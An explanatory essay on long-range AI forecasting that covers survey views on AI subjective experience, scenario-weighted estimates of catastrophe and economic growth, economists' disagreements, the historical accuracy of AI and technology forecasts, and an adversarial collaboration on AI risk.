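*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 825 US adults. Their median estimate of the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience was 5%, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would never have it was 25%, compared with 10% among AI researchers.

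Progress in AI could change the public's beliefs about whether AI systems have experiences, even without new evidence. In the survey, most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. A majority of AI researchers did not think so for any of the abilities covered. As AI systems take on such work, people may conclude that the systems have feelings, or they may decide that the work never required any. People attached to AI companions seem more likely to conclude that the systems have feelings.

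Both groups were more willing to assign duties than rights, even to an AI system they were confident had experiences. Large majorities thought it should be held responsible for its actions and behave honestly. Political rights such as voting had some of the weakest support. One practical reason for caution about voting rights is that a system able to copy itself could multiply its votes, which would be another way for people to lose political influence.

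The public and AI researchers disagreed about whether anyone should build such systems. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never build them and 31% disagreed, while among AI researchers only 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. Caviola and Saad asked their participants about a ban until 2040, and only 8 of 65 thought it would be bad. Supporters wanted time to understand consciousness better and to prepare laws and institutions. Opponents argued that a ban could make the arrival of digital minds more abrupt, because companies would have far more computing power by 2040 and could create large numbers of them almost at once.

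## How uncertainty about the next decade carries into fifty-year forecasts

Forecasts of growth, catastrophe, political power and digital minds all depend on how capable AI becomes in the next few years. Nobody knows that yet, so a forecast for 2076 has to allow for several possible versions of 2030. Forecasters can do this by making a separate forecast for each version and weighting it by how likely that version is:

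P(outcome by T) = the sum, over all scenarios, of P(scenario by 2030) × P(outcome by T in that scenario)

### Pace and consequences

Take the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which LEAP's median expert put at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute gave no figure for the moderate scenario, so the calculation below uses 4% purely as an illustration. For the weights, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The total is:

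0.386 × 2% + 0.474 × 4% + 0.140 × 10% = 4.1%

The 4.1% is nobody's forecast, because the weights and the risks come from different groups of people. But the calculation shows how the total depends on both. Someone who expects much faster progress might give the three scenarios weights of 10%, 30% and 60%. Someone else might accept the economists' weights but think that rapid progress would bring a 50% risk of catastrophe. The table gives the total risk by 2100 for each combination of weights and risks.

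| Chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress | Total if the risk in the rapid scenario is 10% | Total if it is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38.6%, 47.4%, 14.0% | 4.1% | 9.7% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 7.4% | 31.4% |

For a forecaster who starts at 4.1%, the faster weights alone add 3.3 percentage points and the higher risk alone adds 5.6. Making both changes raises the forecast to 31.4%, rather than the 13% that adding them would give, because the forecast multiplies beliefs about pace by beliefs about consequences. The faster weights put 46 more points of probability on the rapid scenario, and the risk in that scenario is 40 points higher, which adds a further 0.46 × 40, or 18.4 points.

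How much a disagreement about pace matters depends on what people expect rapid progress to do. Two people with these different weights end up 3.3 percentage points apart if both think the risk in the rapid scenario is 10%, and 21.7 points apart if both think it is 50%. People who are nearly sure that progress will be slow can disagree strongly about what rapid progress would do and still give similar estimates of total risk.

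The missing figure for the moderate scenario matters too, because the economists gave that scenario almost half the probability. If the risk there were 2%, the same as in the slow scenario, the total would be 3.1%. If it were 10%, the same as in the rapid scenario, the total would be 6.9%. That range is wider than the change in the total from using the faster weights with the original risks.

Multiplying a group's average estimates can also understate the average risk its members expect, if those who think rapid progress is more likely tend to think it more dangerous. Suppose half of a group gives rapid progress a 10% chance and thinks it would bring a 5% risk, while the other half puts both at 50%. The group's average probability of rapid progress is 30% and its average risk is 27.5%, which multiply to about 8%. But multiplying each half's own estimates gives 0.5% and 25%, which average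 about 13%. There is some sign of this pattern in the February survey of AI safety leaders, where those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, though the link was weak.

### From ten years to fifty

The weights describe 2030, and how much they affect forecasts for later decades depends on the outcome. In LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe, the risk by 2030 is about twelve times as high if progress is rapid as if it is slow. By 2050 and by 2100, it is five times as high. The ratio falls because a world with slow progress has more time to reach the same capabilities and dangers. In percentage points, though, the gap grows from about 1 by 2030 to 4 by 2050 and 8 by 2100, so a mistake about the next four years causes a larger error in the longer forecast.

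The pace of AI progress matters less for some other outcomes. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The same experts' median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Someone who went from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress would therefore raise their forecast by only about half.

The formula is a good check on whether economic growth forecasts are consistent. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist forecast average annual growth for 2025 to 2029 of 2.0% if AI progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. Weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, these average 2.5%, which matches the median economist's overall forecast. If the gap between 2.0% and 3.3% lasted, the economy would be 13% larger in the rapid scenario than in the slow one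 after ten years and nearly twice as large after fifty.

Over fifty years, an unlikely scenario can also dominate the average. Suppose someone accepts the economists' weights and their growth rates for slow and moderate progress, but thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 10% a year, as a quarter of the AI experts in the survey did for the late 2040s. If these rates lasted, the rapid scenario would account for a quarter of the expected size of the economy after ten years and more than four-fifths of it after fifty. The expected size after fifty years would be 19 times today's, even though this person sees an 86% chance that the economy will be less than four times its present size. Their median forecast would be about 3.6 times today's size, and both figures would correctly summarize the same beliefs.

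### How economists' disagreement divides up

Two economists who forecast different growth rates for 2050 may disagree about how fast AI will progress, or only about what capable AI does to an economy. Karger and colleagues separated these two sources of disagreement using the law of total variance, a rule from statistics.

Variance measures the spread of a set of values as their average squared distance from the mean. If the values are sorted into groups, the total variance equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the groups' averages. For example, suppose one forecaster expects growth of 2% and another expects 4%, and each forecast has a variance of 1. The two averages are each one point from the overall mean of 3%, so the variance between them is also 1. The total variance is 2, half from the uncertainty within each forecast and half from the forecasters' disagreement.

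Karger and colleagues applied the rule by scenario and by forecaster. They asked for each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts, both overall and for the rapid scenario, and fitted a probability distribution to each set. They then worked out what the person must believe about the other two scenarios combined. For instance, someone who expects 2.5% growth overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario, and gives that scenario a 14% chance, must expect about 2.4% otherwise. The analysis left out answers that could not be made to fit together in this way, which removed up to about a fifth of economists' answers on a question.

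The table shows how much of the total variance in the remaining economists' forecasts came from each source.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Adults working or seeking work, 2030 | Adults working or seeking work, 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement about pace | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Disagreement about effects | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about pace | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
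| Each forecaster's uncertainty about effects | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |

Most of the variance comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Even if they all shared the same central forecast, the range of outcomes they considered possible would still be wide. Disagreement about AI's effects accounts for far more of the variance than disagreement about the pace of AI progress, about fifty times as much for growth in 2030.

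The change in the forecasts for labor force participation is the most relevant to the far horizon. The total spread also grew, from a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 4.0 percentage points in 2030 to 6.7 in 2050. Combined with the shares in the table, these figures imply that the standard deviation due to disagreement about effects tripled, from about 1.4 points to about 4.2, while the economists' own uncertainty about effects grew by less than half. For wealth inequality, the share from disagreement about effects rose less, from 13.8% to 19.0%.

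A rough calculation shows why pace counts for so little. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario probabilities between 6.7% and 20%, so two of them typically differed by around 10 points. On average they expected rapid progress to add roughly one percentage point to growth, so a 10-point difference in probability changes an overall forecast by only about 0.1 points. The standard deviation of all the forecasts for 2030 was about 1.5 points, so differences over pace would account for about (0.1 ÷ 1.5)², or 0.4%, of the variance, close to the 0.3% in the table.

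The result therefore depends on how much economists think rapid progress would raise growth. If they thought it would add ten points, the same disagreement about pace would move their forecasts by a full point. The 0.3% figure is a good description of a group who mostly expect modest effects, but a much weaker guide to a debate that includes people who expect growth of 30%.

### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

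The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion. Karger and colleagues quote him as writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI's capabilities will grow, and much less over how quickly firms will adopt AI or how well its services can replace those of people.

Cunningham's best evidence is the assumptions behind published forecasts. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), he points out that most academic forecasts assume AI won't improve. His two examples are Acemoglu's low estimate, which he puts at 0.06% a year, and an estimate of 1% by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. He knew of only two concrete forecasts for an economy with AGI. In one, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, GDP triples in 15 years, or about 7.6% growth a year. In the other, a model from Epoch AI, machines take over all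 work in 2034, and world output by then is ten times its starting size. Cunningham is right if people on each side would accept the other side's forecast once they accepted its assumptions about AI.

Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone whether forecasters would agree if they shared assumptions about AI, because each worked with only one set of assumptions. Forecasts based on similar assumptions about AI also differ a good deal. Aghion and Bunel's figure is about 17 times Acemoglu's, although both extrapolate from what AI can already do. That gap must come from economic assumptions, such as how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds anything from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth, and traces the differences to three assumptions whose predictions people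 can already test. That range mixes different views of AI with different views of the economy, so it doesn't answer the question either.

Cunningham's review of forecasting sites also fits badly with his conclusion. He found that forecasters on Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but little change in economic measures such as the share of people aged 25 to 54 who work or look for work. If they hold both views, they agree with the technologists about AI but disagree with them about its effects. He suggests that the flat forecasts could instead come from combining the predictions of people who expect dramatic change at different times. For example, if ten forecasters each expected employment to collapse in a different year, their average forecast would decline gradually. This could explain a smooth forecast, but one that barely moves over many decades would still mean that most people expect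 little change.

#### Problems with the survey test

Karger and colleagues' survey is a better test because the same people answered both questions, but its scenarios fix what AI can do only up to the end of 2030. Suppose two economists both think that 30% of adults will be working or seeking work in 2050 if AI can do every job by 2040, and 58% otherwise. Both are asked to assume rapid progress by 2030, but one gives a 70% chance that AI will be able to do every job by 2040, and the other gives 10%. Their forecasts for 2050 will be about 38% and 55%. The whole gap comes from their views of AI progress after 2030, but the analysis would count all of it as disagreement about AI's effects.

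This could explain part of the rise from 11.6% to 39.7% in the share for labor force participation, since twenty years leave much more room for AI progress beyond the scenarios. But economic disagreements also grow over time, because people who expect different speeds of adoption will be further apart after twenty years than after four. The survey can't separate these two explanations. If half of the 39.7% came from later AI progress, pace and effects would account for about equal shares.

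This problem affects the forecasts for 2030 less, but their growth figure is an average over 2025 to 2029, while the scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. So even in the rapid scenario, most of that growth happens before AI has the capabilities that define the scenario. Economists may have disagreed about how early those capabilities would begin to appear, which is again a question about AI.

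Treating the slow and moderate scenarios as one also hides some disagreement about pace. The economists disagreed much more about the probability of slow progress than of rapid progress, and the middle half of their estimates for slow progress ran from 17% to 60%. But the median growth forecasts in the slow and moderate scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points. If economists typically differ by 25 points on how likely slow progress is compared with moderate, their growth forecasts would differ by about 0.15 points, or roughly 1% of the variance. That is more than the 0.3% that the analysis attributed to pace, but far less than the 16.1% for effects.

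People may also picture different things when they read the same scenario. The scenarios combine research, creative work and robotics, and someone can accept the label "rapid" while imagining slower progress in some of these. Karger and colleagues admit that this could make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics. They think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. These shared assumptions would reduce the disagreement between them, but would also mean that some people forecast a milder scenario than the one described.

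Cunningham later gave a reason to take that possibility seriously. In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), he admits that after two years of working on the economics of AI, he had only recently asked himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can. His answer was that "things would go bananas." If a specialist took that long to picture the scenario, respondents who had eight hours for an entire questionnaire may have found it difficult too. But an economist can take the scenario literally and still expect slow change, because the survey told respondents that regulation and social habits could delay the use of AI.

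Economists in the survey who gave the rapid scenario a higher than usual probability had slightly higher overall forecasts for growth and slightly lower ones for labor force participation, but their forecasts overlapped heavily with those of other economists. Disagreement about pace therefore explains little of the difference between economists' forecasts for 2030. In LEAP's February survey, the median economist's probability for the rapid scenario doubled while forecasts barely changed, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If rapid progress adds one point to growth, ten more points of probability should raise the growth forecast by only 0.1 points, so either theory would predict nearly unchanged forecasts.

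Karger and colleagues have the better case about economists and the near term. Cunningham's view is more plausible for the long term, where most of the relevant AI progress would come after 2030, and for the wider debate, which includes people who expect much faster progress than most economists do. A survey testing Cunningham's view would have to describe AI's capabilities in 2040 or 2050 and ask about the economy in the same years.

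### What the scenario probabilities measure

A forecast built from scenarios also depends on what people meant by the probabilities they gave. Karger and colleagues asked respondents how likely a panel of experts would be to judge each scenario the best overall match for what AI could do in 2030. The economists' 14% is therefore their average probability that the panel would choose a particular scenario. Some of them may have expected the panel to judge AI's abilities more or less generously than they would themselves.

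LEAP's first version of the question was further from an ordinary probability, because it asked for the share of the panel that would choose each scenario. An expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 15% if it doesn't, should answer 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%. A colleague who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, but expects those shares to be 60% and 5%, should also answer 21.5%.

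LEAP's 23% average for rapid progress could therefore come from people who think rapid progress is unlikely or from people who think it is fairly likely. In the catastrophe calculation, moving 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one raises the total risk by 1.6 points if rapid progress carries a 10% risk, and by 9.6 points if it carries a 50% risk.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) also objects to the wording, arguing that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so people who expected AI to stall had no suitable option. A comment under *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that the institute left out the words "best matching" when it reported the results. The institute quickly agreed to restore them.

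The omission matters because "best matching" makes each scenario cover a much wider range of futures than it describes. Connacher Murphy, first author of the paper that introduced LEAP, replied that the slow option included progress slower than its scenario and the rapid option included progress faster than its scenario. He was speaking for himself, not the institute, and said he wouldn't use the question to judge extreme possibilities. On this reading, someone who expects AI to stall should choose the slow scenario, which answers part of Bouchard's objection. The slow scenario also looks less extreme than it did in 2025, at least for programming, because the best models now often finish the day-long jobs it describes.

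But the rapid scenario covers everything from AI just past the moderate scenario to full superintelligence, and forecasters who put most of their probability on superintelligence may think its risks are far higher than 10%. One risk figure can't represent both them and forecasters who expect less capable AI well. A better calculation would split the scenario in two. If the economists' 14% were divided into 10% for AI just past the moderate scenario, with a 5% risk, and 4% for superintelligence, with a 50% risk, the rapid scenario would contribute 2.5 percentage points to the total instead of 1.4, and four-fifths of that would come from superintelligence.

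None of this affects LEAP's 2% and 10% risks of catastrophe, because panellists estimated them assuming a scenario had already happened. Anyone who distrusts the survey's weights can keep those risks and use their own scenario probabilities in the formula.

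## How well earlier forecasts have done

Weighting scenarios by their probabilities helps only if people can judge those probabilities, and the best test of that skill is to check forecasts whose dates have passed. A few well-known forecasts about AI and a large expert survey from 1964 are old enough for us to check their long-range predictions.

### Forecasts from the first decades of AI

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers would imitate people so well in typed conversation that after five minutes an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine. He thought this would take about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage, and that sixty programmers could write the software in fifty years.

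Ordinary home computers did have about that much memory in 2000, but no program could pass the test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had questioners talk to a person and to GPT-4.5 at the same time. When the researchers told the model to adopt a persona, questioners picked it as the human 73% of the time. Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. The successful programs had learned from text and needed thousands of times as much memory as he expected.

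Herbert Simon, an American economist and AI pioneer, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could not in 1985, and they still can't. In the late 1950s, he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, about forty years after that prediction.

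People tend to repeat bold predictions, so the famous ones may not represent what most experts believed. In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 1% chose ten years, 17% chose 20, 19% chose 50 and 25% chose more than 50. The most common answer was right, since computers still did not have adult human intelligence around 2022, fifty years later.

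Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 that received 170 responses. The median respondent gave an even chance that machines would do most human professions as well as a typical person by 2040. Nobody can check that forecast yet, but respondents also picked the research approaches they thought might contribute most. Cognitive science came first, with 48%, ahead of artificial neural networks at 40% and large datasets at 36%, though all the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on enormous datasets.

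They also noted that predictions of human-level AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Assuming AGI arrives this century, LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050, which was 24 years away when they answered. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to question how much of that date comes from evidence about AI.

### What RAND's experts expected in 1964

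The broadest early test comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. They divided the experts into six panels, on subjects such as automation, space and scientific breakthroughs, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. After each round, the experts saw a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons for unusual ones, and could revise their own. This procedure, the Delphi method, lets people learn from one another without a forceful speaker dominating a meeting.

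For each development, the researchers worked out the year by which each expert saw an even chance of it happening, and took the median.

| Development | Median date | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | The Intelsat network covered the world in 1969 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No fusion power station was running in 2026 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on an IQ test | 1990 | AI models came close only in the 2020s |
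| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | Doctors in Paris reported a clear success in 2000 |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | 2010 or 2020 | Implants let some paralysed people control computers, but extend nobody's intelligence |

The brain link has two dates because two panels considered it. On the scientific panel, the middle half of the answers ranged from 1990 to "never", so the median does not show how little the experts agreed.

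Most of the errors were overestimates. The panels expected a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and people on Mars by 2000. They were writing while the American space budget was growing quickly, and it fell soon afterwards. The panels also made some underestimates. They expected a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000, when it was about 6.1 billion, and expected newspapers to reach homes electronically only after 2000, by which time many people were reading them on the web.

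Under the Delphi method, the range covering the middle half of the experts' answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width between the first and last rounds. But closer agreement didn't make the forecasts accurate. On the IQ test, at least a quarter of the panel at first said "never". After Gordon and Helmer clarified the question, the middle half of the answers ran from 1984 to 2000, and even 2000 was decades too early.

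### How accuracy falls with distance

Individual cases like these can support almost any view of forecasting. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that optimists list old forecasts that look prescient and pessimists list famous failures. A good test would need many precise forecasts, made by different methods, and at least ten years to see how they turned out. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. RAND's panel, for example, expected "reliable weather forecasts" by 1975 but did not define "reliable".

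A list of forecasts made all at once is better evidence, because nobody can leave out the failures. In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived on time. In computing and communications about 80% had, which he attributed to long, steady trends in cost and performance.

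The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a pioneer of forecasting tournaments, has scored forecasts of up to 25 years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

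They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every country the same probability, equal to how often the event happened, which nobody could have known in advance. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject and distance | Experts on the subject | Other forecasters | Always predict no change | Use the actual frequency |
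| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell as people forecast further ahead on both subjects, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. The nuclear experts still forecast fairly well 25 years ahead, giving an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. On borders, experts did no better than the others.

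A question's subject seems to affect accuracy at least as much as how far ahead it looks. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, measures how well forecasters separate events from non-events, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nuclear experts scored 0.97 on the 25-year questions, while the score on the 5-year border questions was only 0.86. One explanation, raised in the commentary *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, is that nuclear proliferation is a technical subject, which would put outsiders at a disadvantage. If so, AI researchers may have an advantage in forecasting what AI systems can do, but little in forecasting politics or employment.

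The study is small, forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and Tetlock and colleagues say they chose easy questions about a quiet period. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance in five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it 67% over 25 years (1 − 0.8⁵). Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised it too little for 25 years. LEAP's forecasts of an AI catastrophe imply a lower yearly risk after 2050 than before, and this mistake could be part of the reason.

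Forecasts of rare disasters are also hard to score fairly. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody used them, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. In the same way, people who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely will outscore worried people every year until one happens.

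### AI forecasts since 2021

The 2022 existential risk tournament also included shorter-range questions, and its organisers can now score 38 of the 172. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to results that AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
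| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but there they were too optimistic. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the questions, so the experts' better record on AI could be due as much to optimism about their own fields as to knowledge.

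Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. The organisers found almost no correlation between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, so the scores are little help in deciding whether to trust the tournament's optimists or its pessimists.

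LEAP's experts have made similar mistakes. In 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the 2040 figure below 30%, according to Murphy and colleagues. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, on 8 September 2026, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that day.

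Because of the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait, the 10% forecast for 2027 will probably earn a Brier score of 0.01. If the institute accepts the solution by 2030, the 20% forecast will score 0.64. That forecast could still have been reasonable, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Seventeen forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus were also surprised. Their median in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though the question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

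On LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, LEAP's median expert forecast a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing in December 2025, about five years earlier than forecast. A reader of the post pointed out that the model had solved 5 of 15 problems, and so small a sample makes this weaker evidence than it first appears.

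Forecasts one year ahead have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the median forecasts for five benchmarks. Two were about right and two fairly close, but the fifth, for a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters who explained their answers had relied on a sense that the test was hard instead of extending the trend in its scores.

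Another dispute, over how soon AI would match the best human forecasters, ended quickly. Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recount in *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

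#### Kokotajlo's essay and Brooks's scorecard

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that became the model for *AI 2027*. He was broadly right that chatbots would attract huge excitement, training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and AI assistants that carry out tasks would arrive by 2026. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, and Meta's Cicero already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. His political forecasts have been less accurate. He described an internet split into ideological territories, each with its own AI-driven propaganda and censorship, but the divisions in 2026 are much less complete. The essay's reputation is also partly due to selection, because few people reread the 2021 essays that failed.

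Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, has been more cautious. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He was right that driverless cars, home robots and crewed space flight would arrive more slowly than their promoters claimed. But he predicted that driverless taxis able to pick people up and drop them off anywhere in an area would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo was running such services in several American cities by 2025.

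Brooks's format favours cautious predictions. A "no earlier than 2032" prediction looks right every year until the event happens, so his scorecard resembles that of a forecaster who always predicts no change. Predicting no change works well over a few years in most fields, but it has not worked well for recent AI.

### Testing Amara's law

Roy Amara, a futurist who ran the Institute for the Future, is usually credited with saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If this saying, known as Amara's law, holds for AI, forecasts of AI's effects are probably too high for 2036 and too low for 2076.

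People can overestimate a technology's effect at first and underestimate it later if they expect steady growth but the real growth is exponential. Suppose they expect the effect to grow by 10 units a year, while the real effect starts at 1 and doubles every two years. After ten years they expect 100 and get 32. After twenty years they expect 200 and get 1,024. The real effect overtakes the expected one after about fourteen years. Brooks has used GPS, the satellite navigation system, as an example. The American military launched the first satellites in 1978 and nearly cancelled the programme several times, but almost every phone now depends on it.

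The record fits the law poorly. Turing, Simon and most of RAND's experts were too optimistic over twenty to fifty years, which is the long run by most standards. Over the short run, forecasters overestimated carbon capture, as the law predicts, but underestimated AI. The law gives no dates for "short" and "long", so almost any outcome can fit it. A defender could say that fifty years is still too short, or that the law concerns effects and not inventions. The usual examples also come from technologies that succeeded, and leave out fusion power and the Moon base, whose long-run effects the experts of 1964 overestimated.

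### From capabilities to social effects

Accurate forecasts of what machines can do don't guarantee accurate forecasts of their effects on society. In 2025, the benchmark forecasts were about right, but forecasters underestimated the growth of AI revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The median forecast of RAND's automation panel was that office automation would displace a quarter of the workforce in the second half of the 1970s. The panel also thought a law cutting the working week by a fifth was fairly likely, and a third of its members expected social upheaval. Offices did adopt computers, but the share of American adults working or looking for work rose from 59% in 1964 to 67% in 2000, largely because more women took jobs. Simon, by contrast, expected people to stay employed even when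 machines could do everything, because they would move to the work at which machines had the smallest advantage. He was right about employment, but machines that can do everything have not arrived, so his reason remains untested.

Two errors in a forecast can also cancel out. Tetlock and colleagues describe one forecaster who in 1997 saw a 20% chance that the North Korean state would survive and a 90% chance that it would build a bomb if it did, and another who reversed the two figures. Both would put the chance that North Korea would survive and build a bomb at 18%. An economist who underestimates AI and overestimates how fast firms adopt it could likewise forecast growth correctly for years. The forecast would go wrong only when one error grew faster than the other.

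The Navier–Stokes proof shows that an achievement can come well before its effects. Mathematicians believe the proof is correct, but the 166-page manuscript is very hard to read, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much." He thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. In his interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecaster Dan Mayland compared AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, to explain why he expected driverless cars to spread city by city, with new regulations in each.

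How much a capability surprise should change a social forecast then depends on the delay between the capability and its social effects. Suppose AI can do most office work in 2030 instead of 2040, and firms need twenty years to reorganise around it. The main effects would come in 2050 instead of 2060, so forecasts for the 2050s would have the largest errors. A forecast for 2036 would hardly change, and by 2076 the reorganisation would be over in either case. If firms needed only five years, the main effects would come in 2035 instead of 2045, and a forecast for 2036 would be badly wrong.

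## Whether evidence from the next few years can settle the disagreement

People who disagree about 2100 can still try to agree on what evidence by 2030 would change their minds. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's forecast on a larger question. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups with very different views on the risk of an AI catastrophe to look for cruxes together, a method called adversarial collaboration.

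### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 existential risk tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

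The sceptics first read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could make this century decisive. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists, including one group from DeepMind. Both groups then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

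The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. Over the two months, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

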